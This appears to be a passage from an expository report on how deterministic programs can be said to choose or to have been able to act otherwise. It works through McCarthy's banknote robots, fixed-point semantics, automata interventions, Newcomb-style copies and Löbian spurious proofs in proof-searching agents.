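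McCarthy considers generalising his theory to include this robot. The agent would have preferences between actions, and Choose would not need to mention results. The original theory would be the special case in which an agent prefers one action to another because it prefers the result. McCarthy doubts that the generalisation is useful, because he doesn't see how to represent common-sense preferences between actions except through preferences between their results.

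The rule robot shows that a machine can compare actions without comparing their results, but predicting results lets a robot adjust when they change. Suppose that lifting the $10 note now triggers a $7 fine. A robot that predicts how much money it will end up with can include the fine, calculate that the $10 note would leave it with only $3, and take the $5 note instead. The rule robot will keep taking the $10 note until someone rewrites its rules. This is presumably why Minsky thinks simple rules usually fail on harder problems, where a machine has to imagine what each action might lead to.

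### Stages that settle more and more of the behaviour

We can also describe a decision as the point in a run when the program's action becomes settled, whether or not the program lists any options. The mathematics for this comes from denotational semantics, a branch of computer science that represents the meanings of programs as mathematical objects.

For the first robot, a *behaviour* is a record with six entries, one for what each line stores or returns. A *partial behaviour* is a record in which some entries may be blank. One record extends another if it contains all the other's filled-in entries and possibly more. The record with every entry blank is called ⊥, or "bottom", and every record extends it.

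The code then acts as an *operator*, T, that turns one record into another. For each line, T checks whether the given record contains everything that the line reads. If it does, T carries out the line and fills in its entry. Otherwise it leaves the entry blank. Starting from ⊥, the first three stages are:

- **T(⊥):** Line 1 reads only the desk, so the record now contains the notes, $5 and $10. The other five entries are blank.
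- **T(T(⊥)):** Line 2 reads the notes, which are now available, so the record gains "take $5" and "take $10".
- **T(T(T(⊥))):** Line 3 reads the options, so the record gains $5 in hand for one and $10 in hand for the other. The scores, the best option and the returned action are still blank.

Three more stages fill these in. Applying T again changes nothing, so the complete record is a *fixed point* of T, a record p such that T(p) = p. It is also the *least* fixed point, because every fixed point extends it. This program has only one fixed point, since the right notes force the right options, which force the right results, and so on.

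Some programs have several fixed points. Take the one-line program "return whatever this program returns". A record in which it returns "take $5" fits the code, as does one in which it returns "take $10", but the least fixed point is the blank record. The blank record is correct because a machine running the program would loop forever and never act. Schreiner's *Domain Theory I* gives a numerical example in which the answer for zero must be one, but all other numbers could share any answer, such as six, or have no answer. The least fixed point gives an answer only where a finite number of recursive calls produces one.

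Paul Taylor, in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, proves that the stages lead to a least fixed point for a wide class of operators. The main condition is that T is monotone, which means that if q extends p, then T(q) extends T(p). More information going in never makes T withdraw something it has already filled in. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. T(⊥) extends ⊥, because everything does. By monotonicity, T(T(⊥)) extends T(⊥), and so on, so no stage contradicts an earlier one.
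2. We can therefore combine all the stages into one record. T leaves this record unchanged, provided that T is also continuous, which means that applying it to the combined record gives the same thing as applying it to each stage and combining the results.
3. Let q be any fixed point. It extends ⊥, so T(q), which is q itself, extends T(⊥). Repeating this shows that q extends every stage, and hence the combined record.

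Taylor's example is a program that calculates the factorial of n (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) from the factorial of n − 1. One stage settles the answer for 0, two settle it for 1, and three settle it for 2. Each answer has a first stage that settles it, though no finite stage settles every answer.

The same is true of an action. The first robot's action enters the record at stage 6, but its choice enters at stage 5, when line 5 fills in the best option. At stage 4, the record contains both scores but no selection. Someone could extend it on paper with either "take $5" or "take $10", so in this sense both options are still open.

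The second robot's action is also blank until its last line, and so is a calculator's answer until it finishes multiplying 17 by 23. We could write any number in the calculator's blank. The stages show when a computation settles its output, but we still need McCarthy's options and scores to distinguish choosing from calculating.

The approach is more helpful when the same program runs in more than one place. If two robots run the same code on the same notes, their behaviour is the same least fixed point. We can then say that the program's behaviour is the one thing to settle, and that both arms move as they do because of it. Someone who predicts the robots by working through their code gets the right answer for the same reason.

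### Whether "not yet settled" depends on the interpreter

A programmer who is certain that the robot will take the $10 will still leave the same entries blank when writing out stage 3, because the blanks don't depend on what anyone knows. "Not yet settled" therefore doesn't refer to somebody's uncertainty, which Worley's third demand rules out.

What is settled halfway through a run might depend on the interpreter, the program that carries out the code. One interpreter may score the $5 note first and another the $10 note. Some start from the last line and carry out earlier lines only as needed. If the halfway point depends on such details, what is settled there may reflect the interpreter more than the decision.

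T removes some of this dependence, because it fills in both scores at the same stage. The order of scoring is accidental, but the code itself makes the selection depend on the scores. Line 5 reads both, so no interpreter can carry it out as written before it has them.

Ties are an exception. If there are two $10 notes on the desk, "the option with the highest score" does not identify a single note. McCarthy's formula avoids this problem by returning a2 whenever the actor does not prefer a1. If the robot's code has no such rule, the interpreter has to break the tie, and the code alone does not determine which note the robot takes.

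A more serious difficulty is that the stages depend on how someone wrote the program. We could replace lines 2 to 5 with the single line "best <- take the largest note". The robot would return the same actions, but its behaviour would be determined in three stages, and the record would contain no options or scores. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, might make a similar change to make the program run faster. An observer reading the original code would then find a comparison that the machine never carried out.

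The NTNU lecture slides *fixed points* describe the fixed-point rules as instructions for an "Eager Theorist" who wants to work out what a program should do. The machine runs an implementation, and people can then argue about whether it did what the theorist prescribed. The stages of T are therefore steps in a theorist's construction, and only a trace of the code that ran can show when the robot made its selection.

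So "not yet settled" meets the third demand, but it is relative to a particular program and level of detail. This seems much less troubling than being relative to an observer's knowledge. The visitor and the programmer who watch the robot know different things about it, but they can both check which code it ran.

### Too simple to be a decision

McCarthy set out to find the simplest system with free will, and he thinks that greedy John, a six-line program, may be about as simple as possible. Many people will think that such a short program is too simple to decide anything, and Dennett has argued that free will depends on complexity.

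McCarthy argued in 2000 that free will comes in degrees, and that a car has none, a chess program has a little, and a human has a lot. The usual chess program scores its moves one at a time and compares only the scores, whereas people compare the consequences in detail. People also think about their set of choices as a whole. A chess player may try to leave the opponent in a "cramped" position, with few moves that aren't disastrous, even without any other reason to think the position is bad for the opponent. The first robot can't do anything like this, because it has a list of options but no way to consider whether the list is too short.

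The criterion still excludes many computations, such as sorting numbers. A sorting program compares numbers, but they do not stand for things the program could do. The robot's entry "take $5" stands for something the robot could do, because the arm would move to the $5 note if line 6 returned that entry.

A harder objection is that we can describe almost anything as selecting among alternatives. For example, physicists can calculate a planet's path by comparing a quantity called the action across nearby paths, so the planet could be described as picking its orbit from among them. But the other paths are only in the physicist's calculation. The planet stores no scores for them, so an observer can't change a score to make it take a different path, the way changing the $5 note's score can change the program's choice.

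The robot's memory needs only a short dictionary, which works for every run. A critic could reply that, with an elaborate enough dictionary, the motions of the atoms in a rock could also stand for the robot's whole trace. But the critic would need the trace already to write that dictionary, and would have to add entries for every further step. This difference is large, although it does not give a precise boundary between systems that compare options and systems that do not.

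### Too practised to be a decision

The criterion may also exclude too much. McCarthy accepts that practice often replaces deliberate choice with an immediate response, and that comparing consequences is too slow in many situations. On his view, an experienced driver who brakes immediately on seeing a child is not exercising free will, though a learner who weighs the alternatives first may be.

This seems right for reflexes. McCarthy contrasts blinking to protect the eye with deciding whether to walk through bushes where a branch might hit it. The claim is less convincing for skills, which people train deliberately and can often explain afterwards.

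One reply is that the comparison took place earlier. Thompson's "Retrograde analysis of certain endgames" describes how a program can fill in a table of chess endings by working backwards from finished positions. That program has to compute where the available moves lead, so the program that plays from the table does not have to. Similarly, while learning to drive, the driver may have considered what happens to cars that brake too late. We can credit the driver with the choice to brake because the same person did the considering and the braking. The second robot never considered anything, so any credit belongs to whoever filled in its table.

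This reply does not help with agents that never compare actions. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that the brain first selects a goal and then works towards it, and argues that reasoning backward from a goal is more tractable than predicting the outcome of each possible action. A robot built this way might start with the goal of holding $10, find that taking the $10 note would achieve it, and act without ever considering the $5. It may still have compared options when it selected the goal. But if someone gave it the goal, then by McCarthy's criterion it made no choice, even though it worked out what to do.

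McCarthy himself mentions chess programs that may take the first move they consider good enough, although Giacomo Bonanno, in *The Material Conditional Is Sufficient to Model Deliberation*, calls it "a trivial observation" that making choices requires comparing alternatives. A robot could similarly examine the notes from left to right and take the first one worth at least $8. If the $5 note is on the left, the robot rejects it and takes the $10. If the $10 note is on the left, the robot takes it at once, and the $5 never appears as an option in the trace. It would be strange if the robot made a decision in the first case but not in the second, since only the order of the notes differs.

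We could avoid this by counting the $5 as an alternative because the robot would have examined it if the $10 note had failed the test. But the robot would then have rejected the $5 too, so this doesn't show that the robot could have taken the $5. It also places the alternative outside the trace, in something the robot did not do.

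## What an agent could have done, defined by replacing its output

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published a definition of "can" that does not require the alternative to appear anywhere in the trace. Their paper, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, does not consider how an agent arrives at its output. An observer replaces the agent's output with others and works out what would result. If some sequence of outputs would bring about a condition, the agent can bring it about, even if it never will.

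On this definition, the second robot could have taken the $5. Its table doesn't list that action for these notes, but if the command "take $5" reached the arm, the arm would move to the $5 note.

### Boxes that signal to one another

McCarthy and Hayes stated their definition for systems of finite automata. A finite automaton is an idealised machine that is always in one of a limited number of states. At each tick of a clock, its current state and the signals it receives determine its next state. The signals it sends depend only on its current state. Several automata joined by signal lines form a system, whose members they call subautomata. One subautomaton might stand for a robot and another for the desk and the notes.

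If nothing outside the system sends it signals, its starting state determines everything that happens in it. McCarthy chose automata to illustrate free will because they are "as deterministic as you can get". He did not think anyone could describe a real person this way. The model might need 2 to the power of ten billion states, and nobody knows a person well enough to list them.

To find out whether a subautomaton can bring about some condition, such as "the box is under the bananas", an observer takes three steps:

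1. Disconnect every signal line that comes out of the subautomaton.
2. Connect input lines from outside the system in their place, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Check whether any sequence of signals on the new lines would eventually put the system in a state that meets the condition.

If there is such a sequence, the subautomaton can bring the condition about.

### "I can, but I won't"

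McCarthy's example has three automata. In the equations below, a1(t) is the state of automaton 1 at time t, and likewise for a2 and a3. Automaton 1 sends the signal s1 and automaton 3 sends s3, while s2 never changes.

```
a1(t+1) = a1(t) + s2(t)
a2(t+1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2 × s3(t)
a3(t+1) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise a3(t) + 1

s1(t) = 2 if a1(t) = 0, otherwise 1
s2(t) = 1
s3(t) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise 1
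```

All three start in state 0, and the condition of interest is that automaton 2 is in state 1.

If nobody interferes, this never happens. At time 0, automaton 1 is in state 0, so it sends 2, while automaton 3 sends 0. Automaton 2 therefore moves to 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. After that its state never decreases, because no signal it receives is negative.

Suppose we disconnect automaton 1 and send 1 in place of the 2 it would output at time 0. Automaton 2 then moves to state 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but won't.

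Now we reconnect automaton 1 and disconnect automaton 3, whose line can carry 0 or 1. Automaton 2 then moves to 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 or to 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Either way it skips state 1 and cannot go back, so automaton 3 cannot put it in state 1.

| Time | State of automaton 2 if nobody interferes | If automaton 1's line carries 1 at time 0 | If automaton 3's line carries 1 at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
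| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The last column shows that automaton 3 can still make automaton 2 skip state 3, though it won't do that either, because it stays in state 0 and sends 0 forever. McCarthy took the phrase "I can, but I won't" from his daughter Sarah, who said it at age four.

This calculation doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The observer needs to know what automaton 1 will actually send in order to say "won't", but not in order to say "can". The definition therefore seems to meet all three of Worley's demands.

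McCarthy mentions ignorance when he recommends that robots use this notion of "can" in their own reasoning. A program that decides by reasoning has not yet computed what it will do, so he thinks it should treat an outcome as possible if some sequence of its outputs would achieve it. This ignorance is a reason for a robot to adopt the definition, but the definition would give the same answers about a robot that already knew what it would do.

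### Position instead of program

Once the observer has disconnected automaton 1, that automaton's equations no longer affect automaton 2. The observer would therefore reach the same verdict about any other automaton in the same place. McCarthy concludes that an agent's environment, not its internal structure, determines what it can do.

The two robots can therefore do the same things, since each has the same arm in front of the same notes. If someone glues down the $10 note, neither robot can take it. A kitchen timer wired to the arm could also take the $5. We can use the definition to work out what was available from a position, but we still need something like McCarthy's comparison of options to say whether the thing in that position made a choice.

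People often use "can" in this external way when they talk about freedom. McCarthy remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices by changing what their actions could achieve, not by taking away the kind of free will that some philosophers hope to find in quantum mechanics.

The definition needs an addition if signals also come from outside the system. Suppose a stranger puts the $10 note on the left or the right of the desk, and the arm accepts only "reach left" and "reach right". No fixed command gets the $10 in both cases, so on a strict reading the robot can't take it. McCarthy also gives a looser reading, in which the outputs may depend on the signals the agent receives. A robot with a camera can then take the $10, even if its actual program never uses the camera, because *some* program in its place would look first and reach to the correct side.

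### Joints, nerves and an organ of will

It sounds wrong that a person's abilities depend on their position and not on what they are like. McCarthy answers this by dividing the person into several automata and choosing where to disconnect them. This report calls the chosen point the cut.

If the cut is at the joints, the observer can feed in any sequence of joint movements. This is the right cut for asking whether a man can fit through a hole. But it implies that he can also run at top speed for an hour or jump over a building, since there are movements of his joints that would do either.

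Moving the cut inward, to where nerve impulses reach the muscles, takes the limits of his muscles into account, so he can no longer jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never tried, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

To rule out the unicycle, McCarthy imagines an "organ of will" that makes decisions and sends them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge and tries to carry them out. If we replace only this organ's output, the man can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. He could dial those digits if someone read them out. McCarthy doubts that any part of the brain is an organ of will, but thinks the idea may be useful as an approximation.

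Even this cut does not cover every use of "can". For example, someone might say "I cannot go without saying goodbye" because leaving that way would hurt a child's feelings. We could keep narrowing the notion until a person can do only what they actually do, but then it would be useless. McCarthy thinks it is a mistake to look for a single best cut, since people use several, sometimes in the same sentence. In a letter on *Free will and determinism* (1984), he kept the 1969 definition but admitted that the original paper had not made this variety of uses clear enough.

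The robots' programs can also be cut in more than one place. If the cut comes after line 6, both robots can take the $5. If it comes before line 1, so that the observer controls only which notes the program registers, neither robot can take the $5 when a $10 note is registered. Changing the stored score of the $5 note, the test that exposed the decoy program, amounts to a cut between lines 4 and 5.

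Replacing the output also ignores any effects the program has other than through its output. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give the example of an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. If an observer replaces the agent's output with the action that takes the most computation to find, the agent performs that action without doing the computation, and the observer misses the heat the computation would have produced.

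### Interventions on causal graphs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general method for working out the effects of such a change. It uses a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates everything downstream.

Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, illustrates this with the number of people at a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To work out whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, and ignore the season, without having to explain why it was sunny.

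Replacing an automaton's output is the same operation as an intervention in Pearl's sense. The observer removes whatever normally determines the signal, sets it to a chosen value, and lets the rest of the system run. In Pearl's terms, an agent can bring about a condition if the condition holds after some series of interventions on its outputs. Pearl's version also works with probabilities, which McCarthy and Hayes's automata do not need.

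The graph does not determine which node stands for the agent's choice. Salamon compares a cut at the action with a cut at the agent's "innards", meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. The two cuts give different results in Newcomb's problem, where Omega offers an agent two boxes and the agent may take both or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

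If we replace only the agent's action, Omega's prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Suppose instead that Omega predicts by scanning the agent's innards, and we replace those before the scan. Then the prediction changes too, and if the new innards lead the agent to take one box, Omega will have put in the million. An observer who says that the agent "could have taken one box" should therefore specify whether they mean replacing only the action or replacing the innards that produce it.

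### The Martian who groups heads together

All of this assumes that the observer has divided the world into the right parts. McCarthy raises the difficulty himself with two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a group of people, while the other sees two things, one made up of all the heads and the other of all the bodies.

The second Martian will give different answers about what can happen. If Ann and Ben are at the meeting, the heads taken together can make Ann reach for the $5 note while Ben waves, because the observer may feed any signals into the two bodies. But nothing in this scheme corresponds to Ann, so "Ann could have taken the $5" is neither true nor false. McCarthy adds in a note that an even stranger observer might divide matter into overlapping waves that fill the whole room.

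The first Martian can reply that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads. This will be especially clear when the meeting ends, because the heads will stop affecting one another but go on moving their own bodies.

McCarthy supports this with a counting argument. We can write the states of an automaton with no inputs into the squares of a grid, so that the row gives the state of one part and the column gives the state of another. Every way of filling in the grid divides the automaton into two interacting parts, so there are enormously many divisions. But in most of them, each part has to signal its exact state to the other at every tick, so the parts are hardly separate. A good division needs only a few different signals.

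McCarthy does not work out how rare good divisions are, but we can get an idea from the small case of dividing 100-state automata into two parts, each with ten states and only two different signals to send.

1. Any of the 100 states can come after each state, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ automata.
2. In a given grid, there are 2⁹ ways to sort the ten columns into at most two groups, one for each signal. There are then 10²⁰ possible rules that give the next row from the current row and the signal. The same goes for the columns, so at most (2⁹ × 10²⁰)², or about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵, automata fit the grid.
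3. If we ignore the order of the rows and columns, there are 100!/(10! × 10!), or about 7 × 10¹⁴⁴, different grids.
4. Multiplying these gives at most about 2 × 10¹⁹⁰ automata with such a division, which is fewer than one in five billion.

McCarthy argues that if good divisions are this rare, an automaton that has one is very unlikely to have a second that is really different. He concludes that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status".

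That conclusion is less safe for the real world, which clearly isn't a random pick from all possible automata. Systems with a regular structure can have several good divisions at once. For example, there are three ways to divide three robots in separate rooms into two parts that never interact, though all three ways agree on where one robot ends and the next begins.

The counting argument therefore works better against the second Martian than against someone unsure whether to divide a person at the joints or at the nerves, since both are sensible places. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises this kind of objection, arguing that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame", which consists of a choice of boundary, causal variables and other commitments.

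People often agree on a division because they share a theory. *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (McCarthy, 1983) describes two ski instructors who watch a student fall. One says he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. The other blames where he put his weight, but changes her mind after they watch a videotape. They can settle the matter because both think of a skier as a set of joints on a slope, and can imagine changing one movement while holding the others fixed. Neither asks what would have made the student bend his knees. If they did, they might have to consider a childhood accident that stiffened his knees, and how much he would have eaten if it hadn't happened.

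McCarthy thinks such a claim is objectively true or false if there are good reasons to prefer the theory behind it. *Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy, 1999) develops the idea. Pearl criticised the paper in the *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* review discussion. He objected that everyone agrees on holding other things fixed, but a theory has to specify *which* things. His own answer is to hold fixed the mechanisms that determine each variable. Costello and McCarthy conceded that their main theorem comparing the two approaches did not cover where the components or the mechanisms come from.

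So what an agent "could have" done depends on how we divide the world, and nobody has a complete rule for choosing a division. But it does not depend on what an observer knows about the outcome. Any two people who draw the line between the first robot's program and its arm will agree that the robot could have taken the $5.

### Two copies of one program

The definition also assumes that an observer can replace one output without changing anything else. This is less straightforward if another machine is running the same program.

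Put two robots in separate rooms, with identical programs and identical inputs. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. These are the payoffs to either robot in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This robot cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This robot defects | 3 | 1 |

We can first replace the output of only one robot. If the program defects, both robots get 1, and making this robot cooperate would reduce its payoff to 0. If the program cooperates, both get 2, and making this robot defect would raise its payoff to 3. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, and also when the observer is unsure what the other robot will do. If the other robot cooperates with probability p, this robot's expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting.

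We can instead replace the program's output everywhere it runs. The robots each get 2 if the new output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so cooperating is now better by 1.

We can see where the two calculations part ways by writing the game itself as a program, with a slot for the robots' code:

```
1. mine   <- the output of the code in the slot
2. theirs <- the output of the code in the slot
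3. return the payoff to me, given mine and theirs
```

Someone searching for the best code to put in the slot will find that "return cooperate" yields 2 and "return defect" yields 1. The payoffs of 3 and 0 never occur, because lines 1 and 2 run the same code. To replace a single output, we have to add a line after line 2 that overwrites "mine" with a value from outside. The dispute is then whether anything in the situation corresponds to that extra line. A loose wire in one robot would correspond to it, but rewriting the code both robots share would not.

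Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about programmers. A programmer who can alter one robot after the copying, but before it acts, should make it defect. A programmer writing the code that both robots will run should make it cooperate. Each calculation is right for one of these programmers, so the two conflict only when we ask which one the robot itself should use.

Causal decision theory judges actions by what they cause. It uses Pearl's own notion of intervention, which changes the agent's physical act. Its defenders point out that neither robot affects the other, and many of them accept that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes intervening on the output of the agent's decision function instead. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023)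 describes a physical intervention as changing what the source code compiles to in one machine, and a logical intervention as changing how it compiles in all of them.

Replacing the innards of one robot doesn't reach the other copy either, as Salamon notes, unless those innards physically influence it. Her three places to intervene therefore give three different patterns:

| What the observer replaces | Does Omega's prediction change? | Does the other copy's output change? |
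|---|---|---|
| One robot's action | No | No |
| One robot's innards, before Omega scans them | Yes | No |
| The output of the algorithm, wherever it runs | Yes | Yes |

Replacing an output always describes something that the system would not do by itself. Automaton 1, for example, never sends 1 at time 0. The usual objection to replacing only one output is that it describes something impossible, since identical programs with identical inputs can't do different things, but this reasoning would rule out every other replacement too. That includes replacing the output everywhere, which raises the further problem of how the same code could have returned anything else.

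A better argument for replacing the output everywhere is that there is only one thing to replace. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an agent who controls its own algorithm also controls its twin's, because they are the same algorithm. Soares adds in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that if an algorithm runs in several places, there is no further fact about which instance is really "you". This is persuasive for an agent working out what to do, but less so for an observer, who can point to the robot on the left and ask what *that* one could have done.

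To replace an algorithm's output everywhere, an observer also has to know which physical processes implement that algorithm. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there is no real fact about this. Suppose two calculators are alike except that one shows a minus sign wherever the other leaves it out. Whether they compute the same thing seems to depend on what the sign means to the people who use them. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that this doesn't matter, because the theory only needs the calculators to match once we relabel their outputs, and they do.

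The reply works for the calculators, but the two robots with the banknotes are harder because they share a policy but not their code. If "the same program" means the same policy, replacing the first robot's output everywhere makes the second robot take the $5 as well, but if it means the same code, the second robot still takes the $10. An observer who replaces a single output doesn't have to choose between these meanings, because they only need to find the wire that leads to the arm.

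## What would have happened if a known program had acted differently

When an observer replaces an output at the wire, the code still returns what it always returns and only the arm receives something else, so there is no contradiction. People also ask what would have happened if the code itself had returned something different, which is much harder to make sense of when the code is known.

Suppose the first robot's code returns "take $5" for the $5 and $10 notes. Carrying out its six lines gives "take $10", and a run returns only one action, so the supposition is as false as 17 × 23 = 400. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If the code returns "take $5", then "the code returns 'take $5' or the robot gets a million dollars" is true. But the code does not return "take $5", so the robot must get a million dollars, and the same steps also prove that it gets nothing.

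The trouble comes from reading "if" as the material conditional, which is true unless its first part is true and its second part is false. On this reading, anything follows from "the code returns 'take $5'". Only some conclusions are supposed to follow in a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Most people would say that if the code had returned "take $5", the robot would have got $5.

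In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call a counterfactual with a logically impossible condition a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. That reasoning would still seem valid after a proof that P ≠ NP, even though in formal logic we could then derive any other consequence from P = NP just as well.

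Probabilities do not help either. The usual formula for the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is certain it won't do A gets 0/0 from this formula.

The first robot doesn't have this problem, because line 3 calculates the money from the notes without reference to what the code will return. A program that reasons about its own code can have it. Researchers study such programs because an agent may need to recognise copies of itself, or predictions of its behaviour, in its environment.

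### A robot that acts on proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program of this kind for the same two notes. In words, it runs like this:

```
1. for a fixed time, search for proofs of statements of the form
   "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y",
   where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
2. if the search finds one with x greater than y, return "take $5"
3. otherwise return "take $10"
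```

The program has a complete description of the desk and of its own code. We can let it search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what they do. We assume below that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

If the search runs for long enough, the robot takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to find nothing with x greater than y and the robot to take the $10 as a result.

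The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. This is surprising because, if PA is sound, the quoted statement is true for every P, yet PA can prove it only when PA also proves P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction: if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

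The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. PA can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable. Combining this with L gives P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. We are given that if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true.
3. But that is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2, P follows. PA can carry out all of these steps, so PA proves P.

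Now let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the search finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the robot takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a material conditional with a false first part is always true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
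5. The search finds the proof, and the robot takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The robot leaves the $10 because of a conditional that is true only because it leaves the $10. Everything it has proved is true, and more thinking would not change its decision. The same theorem has a more welcome use in programs that cooperate once each can prove that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) verifies this result in the proof checker Lean.

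Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, since their code takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed program would search for proofs of what each action yields, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. That program takes the $10 here because the genuine proofs are very short. But if someone replaces the desk with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly change in length, so the program can find a spurious proof first.

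### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov found a rule that blocks spurious proofs, called "playing chicken with the universe", and Vladimir Slepnev used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The program first checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the program does not take it. If PA proves this for some action, the program immediately takes that action.

We can see how it works by giving the rule to a robot that looks for a proof of what each note would yield and takes the better one:

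1. Suppose PA proves that the robot doesn't take the $10. The rule makes the robot take it, so PA has proved something false. Since PA is sound, there is no such proof, and likewise none for the $5.
2. PA does prove "if the robot takes the $10, it gets $10", from the description of the desk alone. It proves the corresponding statement for the $5 too.
3. If PA also proved "if the robot takes the $10, it gets $0", the robot could not take the $10 without getting two different amounts. PA would therefore prove that it doesn't take the $10, which step 1 excludes.
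4. The robot finds only the genuine amounts and takes the $10.

The robot needs to know whether a proof of any length exists. Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions and that no ordinary computer could replace. The oracle is odd here, given that Worley's shorthand for the second demand was "no hypercomputation".

The rule protects the robot by leaving it unable to prove which action it will take. We worked out that it takes the $10, but only by assuming that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove about itself. The robot's alternatives remain possible from its point of view only because its axioms are too weak to rule them out, so this is a mathematical version of the inside view.

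Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. But Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents, something equivalent is unavoidable.

These agents go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and store the first one that they can prove. Suppose that a robot tries $0 first for the $10 note and $5 first for the $5 note. If PA proved that the robot doesn't take the $10, the robot would store $0 for the $10 note and $5 for the other, so it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that it doesn't, and the robot takes the $5. If the robot instead tries the highest possible payoff first for every action, a spurious proof can only give an action that highest payoff.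 The robot would then take some action that PA had proved it doesn't take, which is impossible because PA is sound, so there is no such proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that no other search order guarantees the best result in every problem of this kind.

Adding a little randomness is a seemingly simpler fix that avoids division by zero, because the agent might then take any action, but it can make the agent misjudge its options. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to come with all the other effects of damaged circuits, so it keeps left however good the right path is.

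An agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases if the agent can't predict when it will experiment. But the results only show what happens when it acts *unpredictably*. Suppose an employer who can read an applicant's code is hiring a security guard. The employer may fail to foresee or punish a single random theft, but wouldn't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

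### A definition for observers

So far, the agent has been reasoning about its own act. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Benja Fallenstein calls this a first-person counterfactual, where someone deciding whether to do X thinks about the world where they do X. A third-person counterfactual comes up when someone judges whether *another* agent should have done X instead of Y. The two are closely related, since we can write an agent that evaluates its own actions using a good third-person notion, and we can try to apply a first-person notion to other agents.

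Fallenstein takes the second route. An agent has a numbered list of actions, and its world has a numbered list of outcomes, from best to worst. The logic proves that the agent takes exactly one action and that exactly one outcome occurs. Action i leads to outcome j if two conditions hold:

- The logic proves "if the agent takes action i, outcome j occurs".
- The logic does not prove "the agent does not take action i".

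The second condition is there to exclude conditionals that are true only because the agent doesn't take the action. For each action, there are three possible cases:

| What the logic proves | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The action implies exactly one outcome | The action leads to that outcome |
| The agent does not take the action | No answer ("not enough counterfactuals") |
| Neither of these | No answer ("ambiguous counterfactuals") |

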